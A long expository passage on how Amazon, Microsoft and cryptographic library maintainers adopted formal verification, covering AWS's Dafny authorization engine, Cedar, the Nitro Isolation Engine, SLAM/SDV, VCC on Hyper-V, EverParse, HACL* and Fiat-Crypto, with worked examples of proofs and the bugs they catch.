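When a program asks to read a file on AWS, an authorization engine checks the request against the customer's policies and permits or refuses it. Zelkova, by contrast, analyses such policies in advance. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that the engine handles over a billion calls a second. An Amazon talk, *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, gives a lower figure of 34 trillion requests a day, or about 390 million a second.

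After about ten years, the engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change to the Java code would not alter somebody's access, and in 2019 they decided they needed more assurance. They first considered verifying the existing code with OpenJML or KeY, two deductive verifiers for Java, but those tools struggled with the code's exceptions and changing data structures. So the engineers wrote a new engine in Dafny and translated it into Java. They do not name JBMC, the SV-COMP medallist for Java, as a candidate. It would not have been an obvious choice, because they wanted to prove that the engine fully agreed with a specification, not just that it was free of certain errors.

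The core of the specification combines "allow" and "deny" rules as in the Zelkova example. The team proved 52 facts about the specification, including that a matching "deny" rule always overrides any "allow" rule. They then wrote fast code and proved that it always gives the same answer as the specification. For example, the specification takes a few lines to describe how an asterisk matches text, but running that description directly could take exponential time. The fast version needs 220 lines of Dafny, half of them only for the proof.

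The specification and proofs total 11,570 lines, compared with 2,751 for the implementation. Another 1,557 lines describe how Java's libraries behave, which Dafny assumes without proof.

Proof instability delayed deployment by up to 14 days at one stage, when most changes broke at least one proof. The team rewrote the worst proofs so that the solver had less to infer. This lengthened the proofs for the text-processing code from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, the number of unstable proof steps fell from 41 to 4.

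### Comparing the new engine with the old

The team had proved that the new engine matched its specification, but not that the specification matched the old engine. During 2023, the team ran both engines on live requests and compared their answers, starting with 0.1 per cent of requests and increasing to all of them.

The comparison exposed seven kinds of mismatch, all due to the specification, not the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of the specification to simplify the proofs. If a policy permitted access up to 12:00:00.500 and a request arrived at 12:00:00.700, the old engine refused it, but the new engine ignored the milliseconds, treated the two times as equal, and allowed it.

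The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. Amazon switched to it in early 2024, then ran the old engine in the background for another month and found no differences.

Even 10¹⁵ matches don't rule out mismatches at this scale. If n independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 10¹⁵ trials, a rate just under that limit would still produce a mismatch about once every four days at a billion calls a second. The true rate may well be zero, but the test alone can't show it. The comparison also assumes the old engine is correct, so it would preserve any old mistake that customers had come to rely on.

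The new engine is about three times as fast, cutting response time by an average of 65 per cent across services. A careful rewrite without proofs might have achieved part of that gain, but Amazon had no unverified new version to compare it with. The proofs let engineers optimise the code without fear of changing its answers, and the engineers report that no optimisation caused a mismatch.

The project took four years. About a third of the effort went into the specification, implementation and proofs, a third into testing, and a third into translating Dafny to Java. Dafny's standard compiler produced Java that was hard to read, so the team built its own compiler, partly to let the old engine's operators review the result. Random testing found several bugs in this compiler, which has not been proved correct. The live comparison depends on Amazon's private traffic, so outsiders can't repeat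 it.

### Cedar's model in Lean

Cedar is an open-source language in which programmers write access rules for their own applications. It also powers two AWS services, Verified Permissions and Verified Access. AWS (2024) illustrates it with TinyTodo, an application for sharing task lists in which each list has an owner, editors and readers. A simplified rule might be:

```
permit (principal, action == "GetList", resource)
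when { principal in resource.readers };
```

If the programmer types `reader` instead of `readers`, the rule refers to a field that doesn't exist and causes an error when it runs. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes before the rule runs. AWS's *Verification Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) states the theorem behind it: if a set of policies passes the validator, and the data and request fit the declared types, evaluating the request produces no type errors. The theorem doesn't show that the rule is the one the programmer wanted. A rule with `editors` in place of `readers` would also pass, because both are teams.

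Cedar's developers wrote a simple model of the language, proved properties of the model, and separately wrote a fast production version in Rust. They first wrote the model in Dafny and later moved to Lean, after a trial to see whether Lean could match Dafny's speed and proof size on a project of this scale.

AWS links the model to the Rust code through differential testing. A program generates random policies and requests, runs them through both versions and reports any disagreement. According to *Cedar*, a summary of the language's design, the tests number in the millions. AWS reports that the whole process uncovered dozens of bugs, some in the model and some in the implementation.

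Differential testing takes less work than proving the Rust code correct, but it gives weaker assurance, as Chakarov and colleagues point out in comparing Cedar with their own engine. For example, it missed a bug that Kani later found. A function in Cedar could cut text in the middle of a character that takes several bytes, which crashes the program.

Amazon has published Cedar's code, models and tests, so anyone can inspect the code and models and rerun the tests. The developers would have learned little from Lean's leaderboard of mathematical problems about how well Lean would work for an access-control language.

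### A hypervisor proof in Isabelle

Amazon's most ambitious proof covers the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small Rust program that keeps different customers' virtual machines separate when they share a computer. The engine controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, registers and devices. Amazon announced it in December 2025 and has since made it available on all servers with its Graviton5 processor.

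Engineers proved in Isabelle that the verified operations follow their specification and never crash. They also proved two security properties, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine can't change another's private data. Confidentiality is harder to define, because an observer might learn a secret indirectly, for example from an error message.

The usual solution is to compare two possible states of the computer, s and t, that differ only in customer A's secrets. Write s ≈ t if an observer can't tell them apart. The proof must show that

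s ≈ t  implies  step(s) ≈ step(t)

for every operation the proof covers. If no operation makes the two states distinguishable, the observer learns nothing about A's secrets, however long the sequence. The actual theorem makes an exception for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release.

*Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon article, explains why the company chose Isabelle. Lean and Rocq have more expressive logics, but these are harder to automate, and Amazon judged that Isabelle struck the right balance between expressiveness and automation. Engineers could also extend Isabelle's notation to accept part of the Rust language directly, and an ordinary laptop could check a quarter of a million lines of proof in half an hour.

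The proof is still growing. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs and described the engine as correct "for all operations". Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, report 330,000 lines but describe the coverage more narrowly. The proof covers the main operations for managing virtual machines and some error handling, but not yet PCI device management or the virtual interrupt controller. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

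Engineers used Kani and property-based testing alongside Isabelle on the engine. For the locks that coordinate parallel work, they used Verus and Iris, a framework for reasoning about parallel programs.

Outsiders have not yet confirmed the proof. Saidi says Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Redford and Kuan, of the security firm NCC Group, reviewed the wider Nitro System for Amazon in 2022 and 2023, but their review covered its architecture and design and came before Amazon announced the engine.

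### Did Amazon adopt tools or people?

Amazon may instead have made these choices because it hired experts, who then used the tools they had built. Papers list where people work but rarely when they started, so most of the dates below are the latest that a person's link to Amazon could have begun.

| Tool | Contest position | Tool author's link with Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ | No ranking for this job | None found |
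| P | No ranking for this job | Ankush Desai, co-author of the 2013 paper on P, at AWS by 2025 |
| CBMC | SV-COMP entrant | Michael Tautschnig at Amazon by 2020 |
| Kani | No Rust category in SV-COMP | Amazon built it |
| Dafny | No automatic ranking | K. Rustan M. Leino, its creator, at Amazon by 2025 |
| Isabelle | No ranking on industrial code | Lawrence Paulson, its original author, co-wrote the 2026 paper |
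| HOL Light | No ranking on industrial code | John Harrison, its author, at AWS by 2026 |
| cvc5 | SMT-COMP winner | Clark Barrett an Amazon Scholar from 2023 |

For nearly every tool Amazon adopted, someone who helped create it has worked for or with Amazon. This pattern fits Amazon's choices better than contest results do. It also weakens some of the stated reasons for those choices. Leino, who created Dafny, co-wrote the paper that explains why Dafny suited the authorization engine better than its rivals, so the comparison was not neutral.

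But hiring can't fully explain Amazon's choices. Its engineers took up TLA+ in 2011, while Lamport was working for Microsoft. Amazon was also using CVC4 well before Barrett became an Amazon Scholar, and the tool's usefulness seems to have led to that relationship. Experts also don't always bring their old tools with them. Byron Cook had co-written Microsoft's account of its verifier for Windows drivers, but at Amazon he co-authored the CBMC work.

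Experts also matter after a company has chosen a tool, because they can change it. In early 2020, Dafny could not yet generate the Java code that the authorization engine needed. An ordinary buyer might have rejected Dafny, but Amazon built the missing compiler and later a second one. Amazon also maintains P, built Kani on top of CBMC, and extended Isabelle to handle Rust. A company without such experts could choose the same tools and still not get Amazon's results.

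## What did Microsoft adopt, and what did it retire?

Microsoft has worked on verifying Windows code since 2000. It used a device-driver checker for years, then retired it. Its attempt to verify the Hyper-V hypervisor ended before anyone had proved the whole system correct. It also built a tool that generates verified message parsers and put the generated code into the Windows kernel.

### Checking a locking rule

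Windows controls hardware, such as disks and network cards, through programs called device drivers. Hardware makers write many of these drivers, which have to call Windows functions in the right order. According to *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004), the SLAM project began at Microsoft Research in early 2000 to check automatically that C programs correctly use interfaces such as these Windows functions. The Static Driver Verifier (SDV) combined the SLAM engine with a set of rules for Windows drivers.

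Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, explain the method with a rule about locks. A driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation, so it may not acquire a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold. This simplified code obeys the rule:

```c
if (x > 0) acquire(&lock);
count = count + 1;
if (x > 0) release(&lock);
```

A real driver has far too many variables for a tool to try every combination of values. SLAM instead builds a much smaller program that contains only true/false variables, each of which records one fact about the original. This step is called predicate abstraction. The first version records only whether the driver holds the lock:

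```
held = false;
if (*) { if (held)  error(); held = true;  }
skip;
if (*) { if (!held) error(); held = false; }
```

The asterisk means that either branch may run, because this version contains no information about `x`. SLAM explores every path through the small program and finds one that skips the first block, enters the second and releases a lock the driver doesn't hold. It then checks whether the original code can follow the same path, which would require

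¬(x > 0) ∧ x > 0

No value of `x` satisfies this formula, so the error is due to the missing detail. SLAM adds the fact "x > 0" as a second true/false variable:

```
held = false;
positive = *;
if (positive) { if (held)  error(); held = true;  }
skip;
if (positive) { if (!held) error(); held = false; }
```

Now the small program either enters both blocks or skips both, and neither path reaches an error. Every execution of the C code corresponds to an execution of the small program, so this proves that the C code obeys the rule. The whole cycle is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

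The same cycle can find a real defect. If the middle line were `x = x + 1`, the formula for the suspicious path would be ¬(x > 0) ∧ x + 1 > 0. Since x = 0 satisfies this formula, SLAM would report the path to the developer.

The cycle may never end, because each new fact can lead to another false path. Still, SLAM reached a definite answer more than 96 per cent of the time on large classes of drivers. Most driver rules concern the order of calls, so a few facts are usually enough. SLAM did less well with rules about complex data structures, could not handle programs of several hundred thousand lines, and treated each program as if it ran on a single thread.

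### What SDV found

Ball, Levin and Rajamani report results for several versions of SDV. WDM is the older Windows interface for drivers, and WDF is newer and simpler.

| SDV version | Drivers | Real defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 30 samples for Windows Server 2003 | About 1 per driver |
| 1.4 and 1.5 | WDM samples for Windows Vista | About 1 per 2 drivers |
| 1.6 | WDF samples for Windows Server 2008 | 1 per 3 drivers |
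| 2.0 | 140 WDM and WDF drivers, during Windows 7 development | 270 in total |

The 270 defects are the strongest evidence for SDV, because Microsoft ran it after all its other tools. The sample drivers mattered too, since hardware makers often copy code from them. Microsoft fixed every defect that SDV found in its own drivers.

On WDM drivers, 90 per cent of the defects that SDV 2.0 reported were real, and 3.5 per cent of checks ended without a result. On WDF drivers, 98 per cent of reported defects were real, and 0.04 per cent of checks ended without a result. WDF's designers had worked on the rules and the interface together. If they couldn't express a rule naturally, they tried to change the interface, so some of the improvement came from making the code easier to verify.

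SDV was also fast enough for regular use. Checking 100 drivers against 80 rules took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, with a limit of 20 minutes for each of the 8,000 runs.

These figures come from SDV's developers, who had no reliable data on drivers from other companies. The evidence is therefore weakest for the hardware makers whose code SDV was meant to improve.

### Why it suited drivers

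Drivers of the same class share an interface, so Microsoft could write a rule once and check it against thousands of drivers. At first, writing rules took expertise, and a senior manager said it required a PhD. In 2007, the SDV team drew up guidelines that let non-experts write rules. SDV 2.0 contained more than 210 rules. Verification experts wrote 60, and software engineers and interns with no experience in formal verification wrote or revised the rest.

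The team also had to write a simplified model of Windows. A driver has no `main` function and runs only when Windows calls it, so SDV used a harness that made those calls. SDV also replaced the Windows functions that a driver calls with short stand-ins. For example, a stand-in might nondeterministically return success or failure. If a stand-in omitted something the real function can do, SDV could miss a defect, so the model was part of the trusted base.

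Driver makers didn't need this knowledge. They gave SDV the script they already used to build the driver, and it returned a list of violations with a path to each one.

They also had a commercial reason to run SDV. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* says that certification for Windows servers used to require results from SDV, a simpler tool called Code Analysis for Drivers, or both. Few other companies can require their suppliers to use a verifier.

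### Why Microsoft retired SDV

Microsoft removed SDV from the Windows Driver Kit, its package of tools for driver developers, starting with the Windows 24H2 edition. Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts* says that the company no longer supports SDV and that CodeQL is now its main static analysis tool for drivers. Developers can still run SDV by downloading an older kit, but Microsoft warns that the analysis will probably fail if they use that kit with a recent version of its Visual Studio programming tools.

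CodeQL stores facts about a program in a database and lets developers write queries to find suspicious patterns. It works on more kinds of driver projects than SDV. A dedicated team at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, maintains its engine. The driver-kit team said the change would balance its resources better and make new checks easier to write.

The change also reduced assurance somewhat. If SDV finished without finding a violation, it had proved that the driver obeyed the rule, provided that its model of Windows was right, whereas an empty CodeQL result shows only that the query matched nothing. CodeQL also can't read SDV's rules. When Microsoft announced the change, it had converted the Code Analysis rules that certification required but only planned to convert rules from SDV. Certification for new Windows versions now requires CodeQL results.

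In replies to the announcement, one driver developer called SDV's retirement good news because running it had become "very problematic", and another said that it had been finding fewer and fewer useful things. A third blamed years of neglect. These posts suggest that SDV had lost much of its value before Microsoft withdrew it, but there are only a few of them, and Microsoft's announcement gives no figures for the defects that either tool finds.

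CodeQL, the new tool, also causes difficulties. In *Lost in CodeQL Land when setting up my VM lab*, a developer preparing a driver for Windows 11 26H1 couldn't tell whether certification required results from one version of CodeQL or several.

### Proving Hyper-V correct with VCC

Hyper-V divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. From 2007 to 2010, Microsoft and German research partners tried to verify it in a project called Verisoft XT, which the German government partly funded. According to *VCC* (Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, 2009), the project aimed to develop a practical method that ordinary developers and testers could use to prove commercial system code correct, and then to verify Hyper-V with it.

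Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues put Hyper-V's size at about 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly, although Microsoft Research's *VCC* gives a total of about 60,000. Hyper-V's programmers hadn't written it with verification in mind.

The project's tool, VCC, is a deductive verifier for C programs in which several threads run at once. Engineers write annotations in the source code, and the normal C compiler ignores them. A simplified example concerns a partition, the record that Hyper-V keeps for each virtual machine:

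```c
typedef struct {
    bool      signaled;
    LifeState state;
    invariant(signaled ==> state == Active)
} Partition;

void send_signal(Partition *p)
    requires(p->state == Active)
    ensures(p->signaled)
{
    p->signaled = 1;
}
```

The invariant says that only an active partition can have a signal waiting. To check that `send_signal` preserves it, VCC asks Z3 for a solution to

state = Active ∧ signaled′ ∧ ¬(signaled′ ⇒ state = Active)

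where signaled′ is the value after the call. There is no solution, so the proof succeeds. Without the `requires` line, Z3 could choose a partition that is shutting down, and the proof would fail. With it, every caller has to prove that the partition is active. The real record has 98 fields.

Hyper-V runs on several processors at once, so another processor may change a value between two lines of code. VCC handles this with invariants that relate each state to the next. In one lock that Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues verify, a single number holds both a flag for a waiting writer and a count of current readers. Under the invariant, the count can't rise while the flag is set. So once a writer has set the flag and then found the count to be zero, no readers remain. VCC could prove that the lock itself worked, while SDV could check only that drivers called such a lock in the right order.

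### Why the Hyper-V proof did not become routine

The work was slow. The team changed its method in late 2008 and had to start its annotations again. By June 2009, its fourteen verification engineers had added about 13,500 lines of annotations and verified about 350 functions. Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues estimate that this covered 20 per cent of the code. At the same pace, the rest would have taken until about the end of 2011, even if Hyper-V had not changed.

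Engineers spent most of their time finding out why proofs had failed. The cause could be a mistake in the code or the annotations, or only that Z3 had run out of time. An average function took about 25 seconds to verify, but the slowest took more than half an hour. Delays of over a minute made the engineers less productive. Improvements to the tools cut the time for one successful proof from 50,000 seconds (nearly 14 hours) to under 1,000.

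There was also a gap between what VCC proved and how the computer behaves. Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz report in *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification* that by the end of the project the team had verified crucial and difficult parts of Hyper-V but had no overall theory, "even on paper", of what made the system correct.

One problem was memory. Suppose that `x` and `y` both start at zero and two processors run these instructions:

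```
Processor A        Processor B
x = 1;             y = 1;
read y;            read x;
```

If each write reached memory immediately, at least one processor would read 1. But real processors briefly queue their writes, so both can read 0. VCC verified code as if writes took effect immediately. That is safe if the code follows certain rules, such as emptying the queue when it switches from writing shared data to reading it. In 2009, VCC did not yet check those rules.

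Another problem was a circular assumption in the proofs. C code needs a working stack and working memory, which Hyper-V sets up largely through its own C code, and the proofs assumed that this setup had worked.

Solving such problems required a precise description of the processor. The project produced a 300-page model of 140 instructions, even though it left out most devices. Processor manuals omit many details that operating systems rely on, and manufacturers share some of these only with their most important customers, under confidentiality agreements. In *Verisoft XT Semantics Stack* (2018), Baumann still named this missing foundation as the main issue, but credited the project with verifying large portions of the code.

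Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) include Hyper-V in a survey of deployed verified systems, which could suggest that its proof was complete. They also point out that the proof relies on VCC, the software VCC runs on, Microsoft's C compiler and Windows, none of which anyone has fully verified.

Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues hoped that Hyper-V's own developers would eventually maintain the annotations as they changed the code. There is no public sign that they did. Proofs were slow and each change could affect many annotations, which probably made this unattractive, although Microsoft doesn't seem to have published its reasons for stopping.

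### EverParse and the messages around Hyper-V

A later project verified a much smaller part of the same system. Hyper-V's Virtual Switch passes network traffic between virtual machines and the network card. It runs in the Windows kernel and reads messages from virtual machines that may be hostile, so a missing check could let an attacker take over the host. Programmers usually write parsers, the code that reads such messages, by hand in C.

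Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues replaced much of this code with the output of EverParse3D, a version of Microsoft's EverParse tool (*Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, 2022). An engineer describes the message format, and EverParse3D generates a C parser with a proof.

Suppose that a message contains a 16-byte table and a field, `offset`, that says where the table starts. The description can state the necessary check like this:

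```
typedef struct _Message(UINT32 size) {
    UINT32 offset { 16 <= size && offset <= size - 16 };
    /* other fields */
} Message;
```

A programmer might have written `offset + 16 <= size`, which has the same flaw as `midpoint`. If `offset` is 4,294,967,290, the sum exceeds the largest 32-bit number and wraps round to 10. A 100-byte message would pass the check, and the program would look for the table far outside the message. EverParse3D rejects a description with this mistake because it can't prove that the addition is safe. It also rejects one that leaves out `16 <= size`, since the subtraction could then go below zero.

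EverParse3D translates the description into F\*, the language of the HACL\* cryptographic library, and builds the parser from components that researchers have already verified. The proof guarantees four things:

- the parser never reads or writes memory it shouldn't;
- its arithmetic never overflows;
- it accepts only messages that fit the description;
- it never reads the same byte of the message twice.

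The last guarantee matters because a virtual machine can share memory with the host. Suppose a parser checks that a message is 100 bytes long and later reads the length again to copy the data. A hostile virtual machine could change the length to 5,000 between the two reads. A parser that reads the length only once will use the same value it checked.

Engineers can also attach small pieces of code to a description, for example to copy a field into another record. EverParse3D proves that this code uses memory safely, but not that it does what the engineer intended. In the Virtual Switch, such code checks the layout of one message, so people have to review that code by hand.

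### EverParse in production

For the Virtual Switch, Swamy and colleagues wrote 5,026 lines of format descriptions, from which EverParse3D generated about 23,450 lines of C in 82 seconds. The code covers nearly 100 kinds of messages in four protocols. Writing the descriptions took careful investigation because some of the formats were proprietary and had changed over many years, and a parser verified against an incorrect description would still be wrong.

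Microsoft required the new parsers to add no more than 2 per cent to the processor time per byte. The parsers met that limit, and in some configurations they were slightly faster than the old code, because reading each byte only once made some copying unnecessary. Microsoft has not released the detailed measurements.

A separate security team reviewed and tested the parsers, and random testing found no defects in them. However, several of Microsoft's testing programs stopped working well because the parsers rejected nearly all their malformed messages before they could reach the code behind the parsers. The EverParse team then helped the testers use the format descriptions to generate valid messages.

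The team also examined old security bugs to see which ones the parsers would have prevented, but it hasn't published the number. The claim that the parsers reduce attacks therefore rests on the proof and Microsoft's internal reviews. Outsiders can inspect the open-source tools, but not the code that Microsoft built with them for the Virtual Switch.

EverParse meets the definition of adoption given earlier. Its parsers shipped in Windows 11 and other releases, and Windows developers can regenerate them during their normal builds. The engineering lead for network virtualisation said the tool helped the team meet deadlines it would otherwise have missed. When Microsoft reorganised a large set of descriptions, the team used F\* to prove that the new version meant the same as the old one.

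Only the parsing code in the Virtual Switch is verified. According to *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025), Microsoft and other commercial users have mostly applied tools like EverParse to network packets with a flat structure. That work extends EverParse to richer formats, including some used in cryptography.

### Rust and Verus

Microsoft's work with Verus, a deductive verifier for Rust, looks more like research than production. The projects behind its Verus leaderboard show that researchers can verify substantial Rust programs, but they don't show that Windows or Microsoft's cloud relies on the results. Amazon's use of Verus on the locks in its Nitro Isolation Engine is closer to production than any confirmed use of Verus at Microsoft.

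### What a change in the code costs

| | SDV | VCC on Hyper-V | EverParse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who wrote the specification** | Experts at first, later engineers and interns | Verification engineers | Researchers and Microsoft engineers |
| **Work after a code change** | Run SDV again | Repair annotations and proofs by hand | Edit the description and regenerate the parser |
| **Who maintained it** | Microsoft's driver-kit team | The research project, until 2010 | EverParse's makers, with the tools in the Windows build |
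| **Outcome** | Retired | Ended unfinished | Shipped in Windows |

Microsoft has not published how often the code changed in any of the three cases, but the work a change required differed greatly. A driver maker could rewrite half a driver and check it again overnight. A Hyper-V developer who changed one function might have had to revise its annotations, the invariants of the data it used and the proofs of its callers. With EverParse, a developer changes the proved code only when the message format changes, and the tool produces the new proof.

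SDV's fate shows that automatic proofs also need upkeep. Driver makers had little to maintain, but Microsoft had to update the rules, the model of Windows and the engine as its interfaces and compilers changed. A checker like SDV is useful only while people can run it, but the parsers EverParse has already generated would keep working and still match their descriptions even if Microsoft neglected EverParse in the same way.

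### What part did contests play?

Microsoft decided to build SDV and to verify Hyper-V with VCC before SV-COMP's first edition in 2012, so the contest can't have influenced either decision. SLAM was instead recognized with the CAV Award, from a leading verification conference. Microsoft Research records that Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani won it in 2011 for showing that SLAM's techniques worked on real programs. EverParse doesn't fit SV-COMP's format because it generates programs instead of checking existing ones.

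Some of Microsoft's engines entered the contest as parts of other tools. SMACK, the academic verifier that settled none of Ford's requirements, translates programs into Boogie, the intermediate language that VCC also uses. SMACK entered SV-COMP in 2015 with Corral, a Microsoft engine that had also replaced SLAM inside SDV. SMACK's failure at Ford is weak evidence of how Corral performed on Windows drivers, for which Microsoft had written the rules and the model of the surrounding system.

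Under SV-COMP's scoring, SDV would have lost an average of 0.7 points per alarm on the older drivers and gained 0.66 per alarm on the newer ones. Points from its proofs would probably have more than offset the losses.

Microsoft's choices matched its own researchers' work more closely than any contest ranking. Its researchers created SLAM and EverParse and led the work on VCC, and all three projects used Z3, which also came from Microsoft. The people who built the tools were therefore available to adapt them to Windows, much as Amazon's experts adapted Dafny and Isabelle. When Microsoft replaced SDV, it again chose a tool from within the company.

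## How did verified code get into cryptographic libraries?

Most of the proofs at Amazon and Microsoft concern software that only those companies maintain. Verified cryptographic code has spread further, into Firefox, Chrome, the Linux kernel and Python, although their maintainers mostly had no part in proving it correct.

### Why cryptography suits proof

HACL\*, a verified library that supplied much of this code, came from Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with the French institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. In its retrospective, Project Everest (2025) gives four reasons why cryptography is a good target:

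- correctness has a fairly short mathematical definition;
- each algorithm needs a manageable amount of code;
- applications depend on its speed, so programmers optimise it in complicated ways;
- a tiny mistake can destroy the security of the whole application.

Public standards also make it easier for libraries to adopt verified code. A standards body has usually published the specification of an encryption algorithm, whereas Amazon had to work out the specification of its authorization engine itself, as Microsoft did for its message formats. Any two correct implementations of the algorithm give compatible results, so a maintainer can replace one with another. The replacement still takes some work, because standards often don't specify how other code calls the implementation.

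### A carry that random tests would miss

Curve25519 is an elliptic curve that web browsers and the messaging service Signal use to agree on secret keys. Its arithmetic consists largely of multiplications modulo the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, meaning only the remainder after division by p matters. Division is slow, but programmers can avoid much of it by replacing 2²⁵⁶ with 38, which leaves the same remainder.

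Suppose that a and b each fit into 256 bits. Their product has up to 512 bits, which the code splits into a high half H and a low half L:

a × b = H × 2²⁵⁶ + L ≡ 38H + L  (mod p)

The new sum can still be a few bits too long, so the code splits it again, into t × 2²⁵⁶ + r, where t is at most 38. It then calculates

result = r + 38t

This almost always fits into 256 bits, and a programmer could easily assume that it always does. It is too large only if r is at least 2²⁵⁶ − 38t, so r must be one of the 1,444 largest possible values (38 × 38 = 1,444). If r behaves like a random 256-bit number, the chance of that is at most

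1,444 / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁴

A computer running a billion random tests a second would need more than 10⁵⁷ years, on average, to hit such a case. In that case, code that drops the extra bit, called the carry, returns a result that is wrong by 38. But an attacker who controls both inputs can choose a large odd number for a, then calculate b so that a × b leaves a remainder of 50 when divided by 2p. This usually triggers the error.

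The fix is to add another 38 whenever the last addition carries. After a carry, the 256 bits hold at most 1,443, so adding 38 can't cause a second carry. This short argument covers every input, including those no test would reach.

OpenSSL had a similar bug in its code for P-256, another widely used curve. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2019) quotes the bug report. According to comments in the code, certain sums could not overflow, but they could. A counterexample showed that the first fix was also wrong.

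### Generating new code with a proof

Erbsen and colleagues built Fiat-Crypto, a tool that generates C code from a description of the arithmetic, including the prime. The code uses shortcuts like the one above. They proved the general method correct in Rocq, so nobody has to write a proof by hand for each new prime. The generated code was as fast as the fastest known C code, and the approach gave competitive results for 80 primes.

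BoringSSL, the Google cryptographic library used in Chrome and Android, replaced existing specialised code with the generated code. *Fiat Cryptography*, a slide deck by the tool's developers, estimates that "probably over 95%" of secure browser connections run code from the tool.

The proof covers only the arithmetic in each connection. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021), a paper on HACL\*, notes that Fiat-Crypto doesn't offer a complete Curve25519 function. BoringSSL also contains a handwritten routine for the extended greatest common divisor. Researchers verified a translation of this routine in Fiat-Crypto, but *GCD* (2026) points out that nothing formally links the translation to the C code. The proof will therefore still pass if someone changes the C.

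HACL\*'s developers write whole algorithms in F\*, verify them, and translate them into C with a compiler called KaRaMeL. The paper *HACL∗*, by Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes proofs of memory safety, functional correctness (the code computes what the specification says) and protection against timing leaks.

A timing leak occurs when an attacker can learn a secret from how long the code takes. The two lines below both choose between `a` and `b`:

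```c
r = secret_bit ? a : b;            /* may take a different path */
r = (a & mask) | (b & ~mask);      /* same steps either way     */
```

In the second line, `mask` is all ones or all zeros, depending on the secret. Code that avoids secret-dependent steps is called constant-time. HACL\* labels each number as public or secret, and F\* rejects code that branches on a secret, divides by a secret or uses a secret as an array index. These rules apply to the source code, but a C compiler can still turn the second line back into a branch.

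The proofs took a lot of work. HACL\* has about 212,000 lines of F\*, including specifications and proofs, which produce 101,000 lines of C. Proving general versions of algorithms and then specialising them reduced the effort. For example, one proof covers the structure shared by all 24 possible combinations of components in an encryption scheme.

Speed was harder to get. For AES-GCM, the cipher that protects most secure web traffic, Everest's first verified assembly version was 3,670 times as fast as its verified C version but 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's. The team then translated OpenSSL's assembly code into Vale, its own language for verified assembly, and proved the translated code correct. One researcher was convinced for two days that OpenSSL's code was wrong in a rare case, then found out why it was right. The resulting verified version matched or beat OpenSSL's speed. EverCrypt,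 the library that combines HACL\* with the Vale code, runs the fastest version the processor supports.

### Where HACL\* is in use

Mozilla adopted HACL\* first. *HACL⋆* (Beurdouche and Zinzindohoué, 2018) refers to the library's announcement for Firefox 57 in 2017. About 17 algorithms in NSS, Mozilla's cryptographic library, now come from HACL\*. NSS has also taken post-quantum code, which is designed to resist quantum computers, from libcrux, a related library in Rust. However, Symbolic Software (2026) traces wrong results in another part of libcrux to an unverified fallback routine.

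Jason Donenfeld added EverCrypt's Curve25519 code to the Linux kernel's version of WireGuard, a system for private network connections. Python adopted some hash functions from HACL\* after someone discovered a security flaw, and later adopted its code for HMAC, which authenticates messages. Protzenko, a HACL\* developer, wrote in April 2025 that Python had taken 15,000 lines in total. Python doesn't always run this code, though. According to CPython's *Algorithm implementations used by the hashlib module*, Python uses HACL\*'s HMAC only when OpenSSL's version is unavailable or disabled.

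### Proving fast code that already exists

Amazon's library, AWS-LC, started as a copy of BoringSSL, so it already had fast code. Amazon and the software company Galois proved parts of that code correct with Galois's Software Analysis Workbench (SAW). An expert writes the specification in Cryptol, a language for cryptographic algorithms, and SAW checks that the program always gives the same result as the specification.

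*Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* reports such proofs for the cipher AES-256-GCM and the hash function SHA-384. The proofs also show that the code has no undefined behaviour, a category that includes many memory errors. Amazon's code for both algorithms was identical to the code in Google's BoringSSL, so Google's users benefited without Google changing anything. The code ran as fast as before because Amazon hadn't replaced any of it.

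Amazon had to combine several tools to verify its code for the curve P-384. The SAW proof assumes the basic arithmetic is correct, relying on proofs from Fiat-Crypto and s2n-bignum, while Rocq handles the mathematics of the curve (AWS, 2024).

s2n-bignum is Amazon's library of arithmetic routines in handwritten assembly language. Engineers prove them in HOL Light, using a model of what each processor instruction does. Because the proof is about the machine code, it doesn't depend on a compiler. The library has routines for seven curves, according to Harrison (2024), and sometimes several versions of a routine for different processors. It has since expanded beyond arithmetic on large numbers. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes a proof of a cipher routine that handles five blocks at a time and accepts between 16 bytes and 16 megabytes of data.

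Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* reports that optimising RSA, an older public-key method, for Amazon's Graviton2 processor made it more efficient, and that formal verification shortened development time.

### mlkem-native and its two kinds of proof

mlkem-native implements ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys. Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance's *mlkem-native* describes it as a modified version of the algorithm's reference code. Its developers check the C with CBMC and the assembly with HOL Light.

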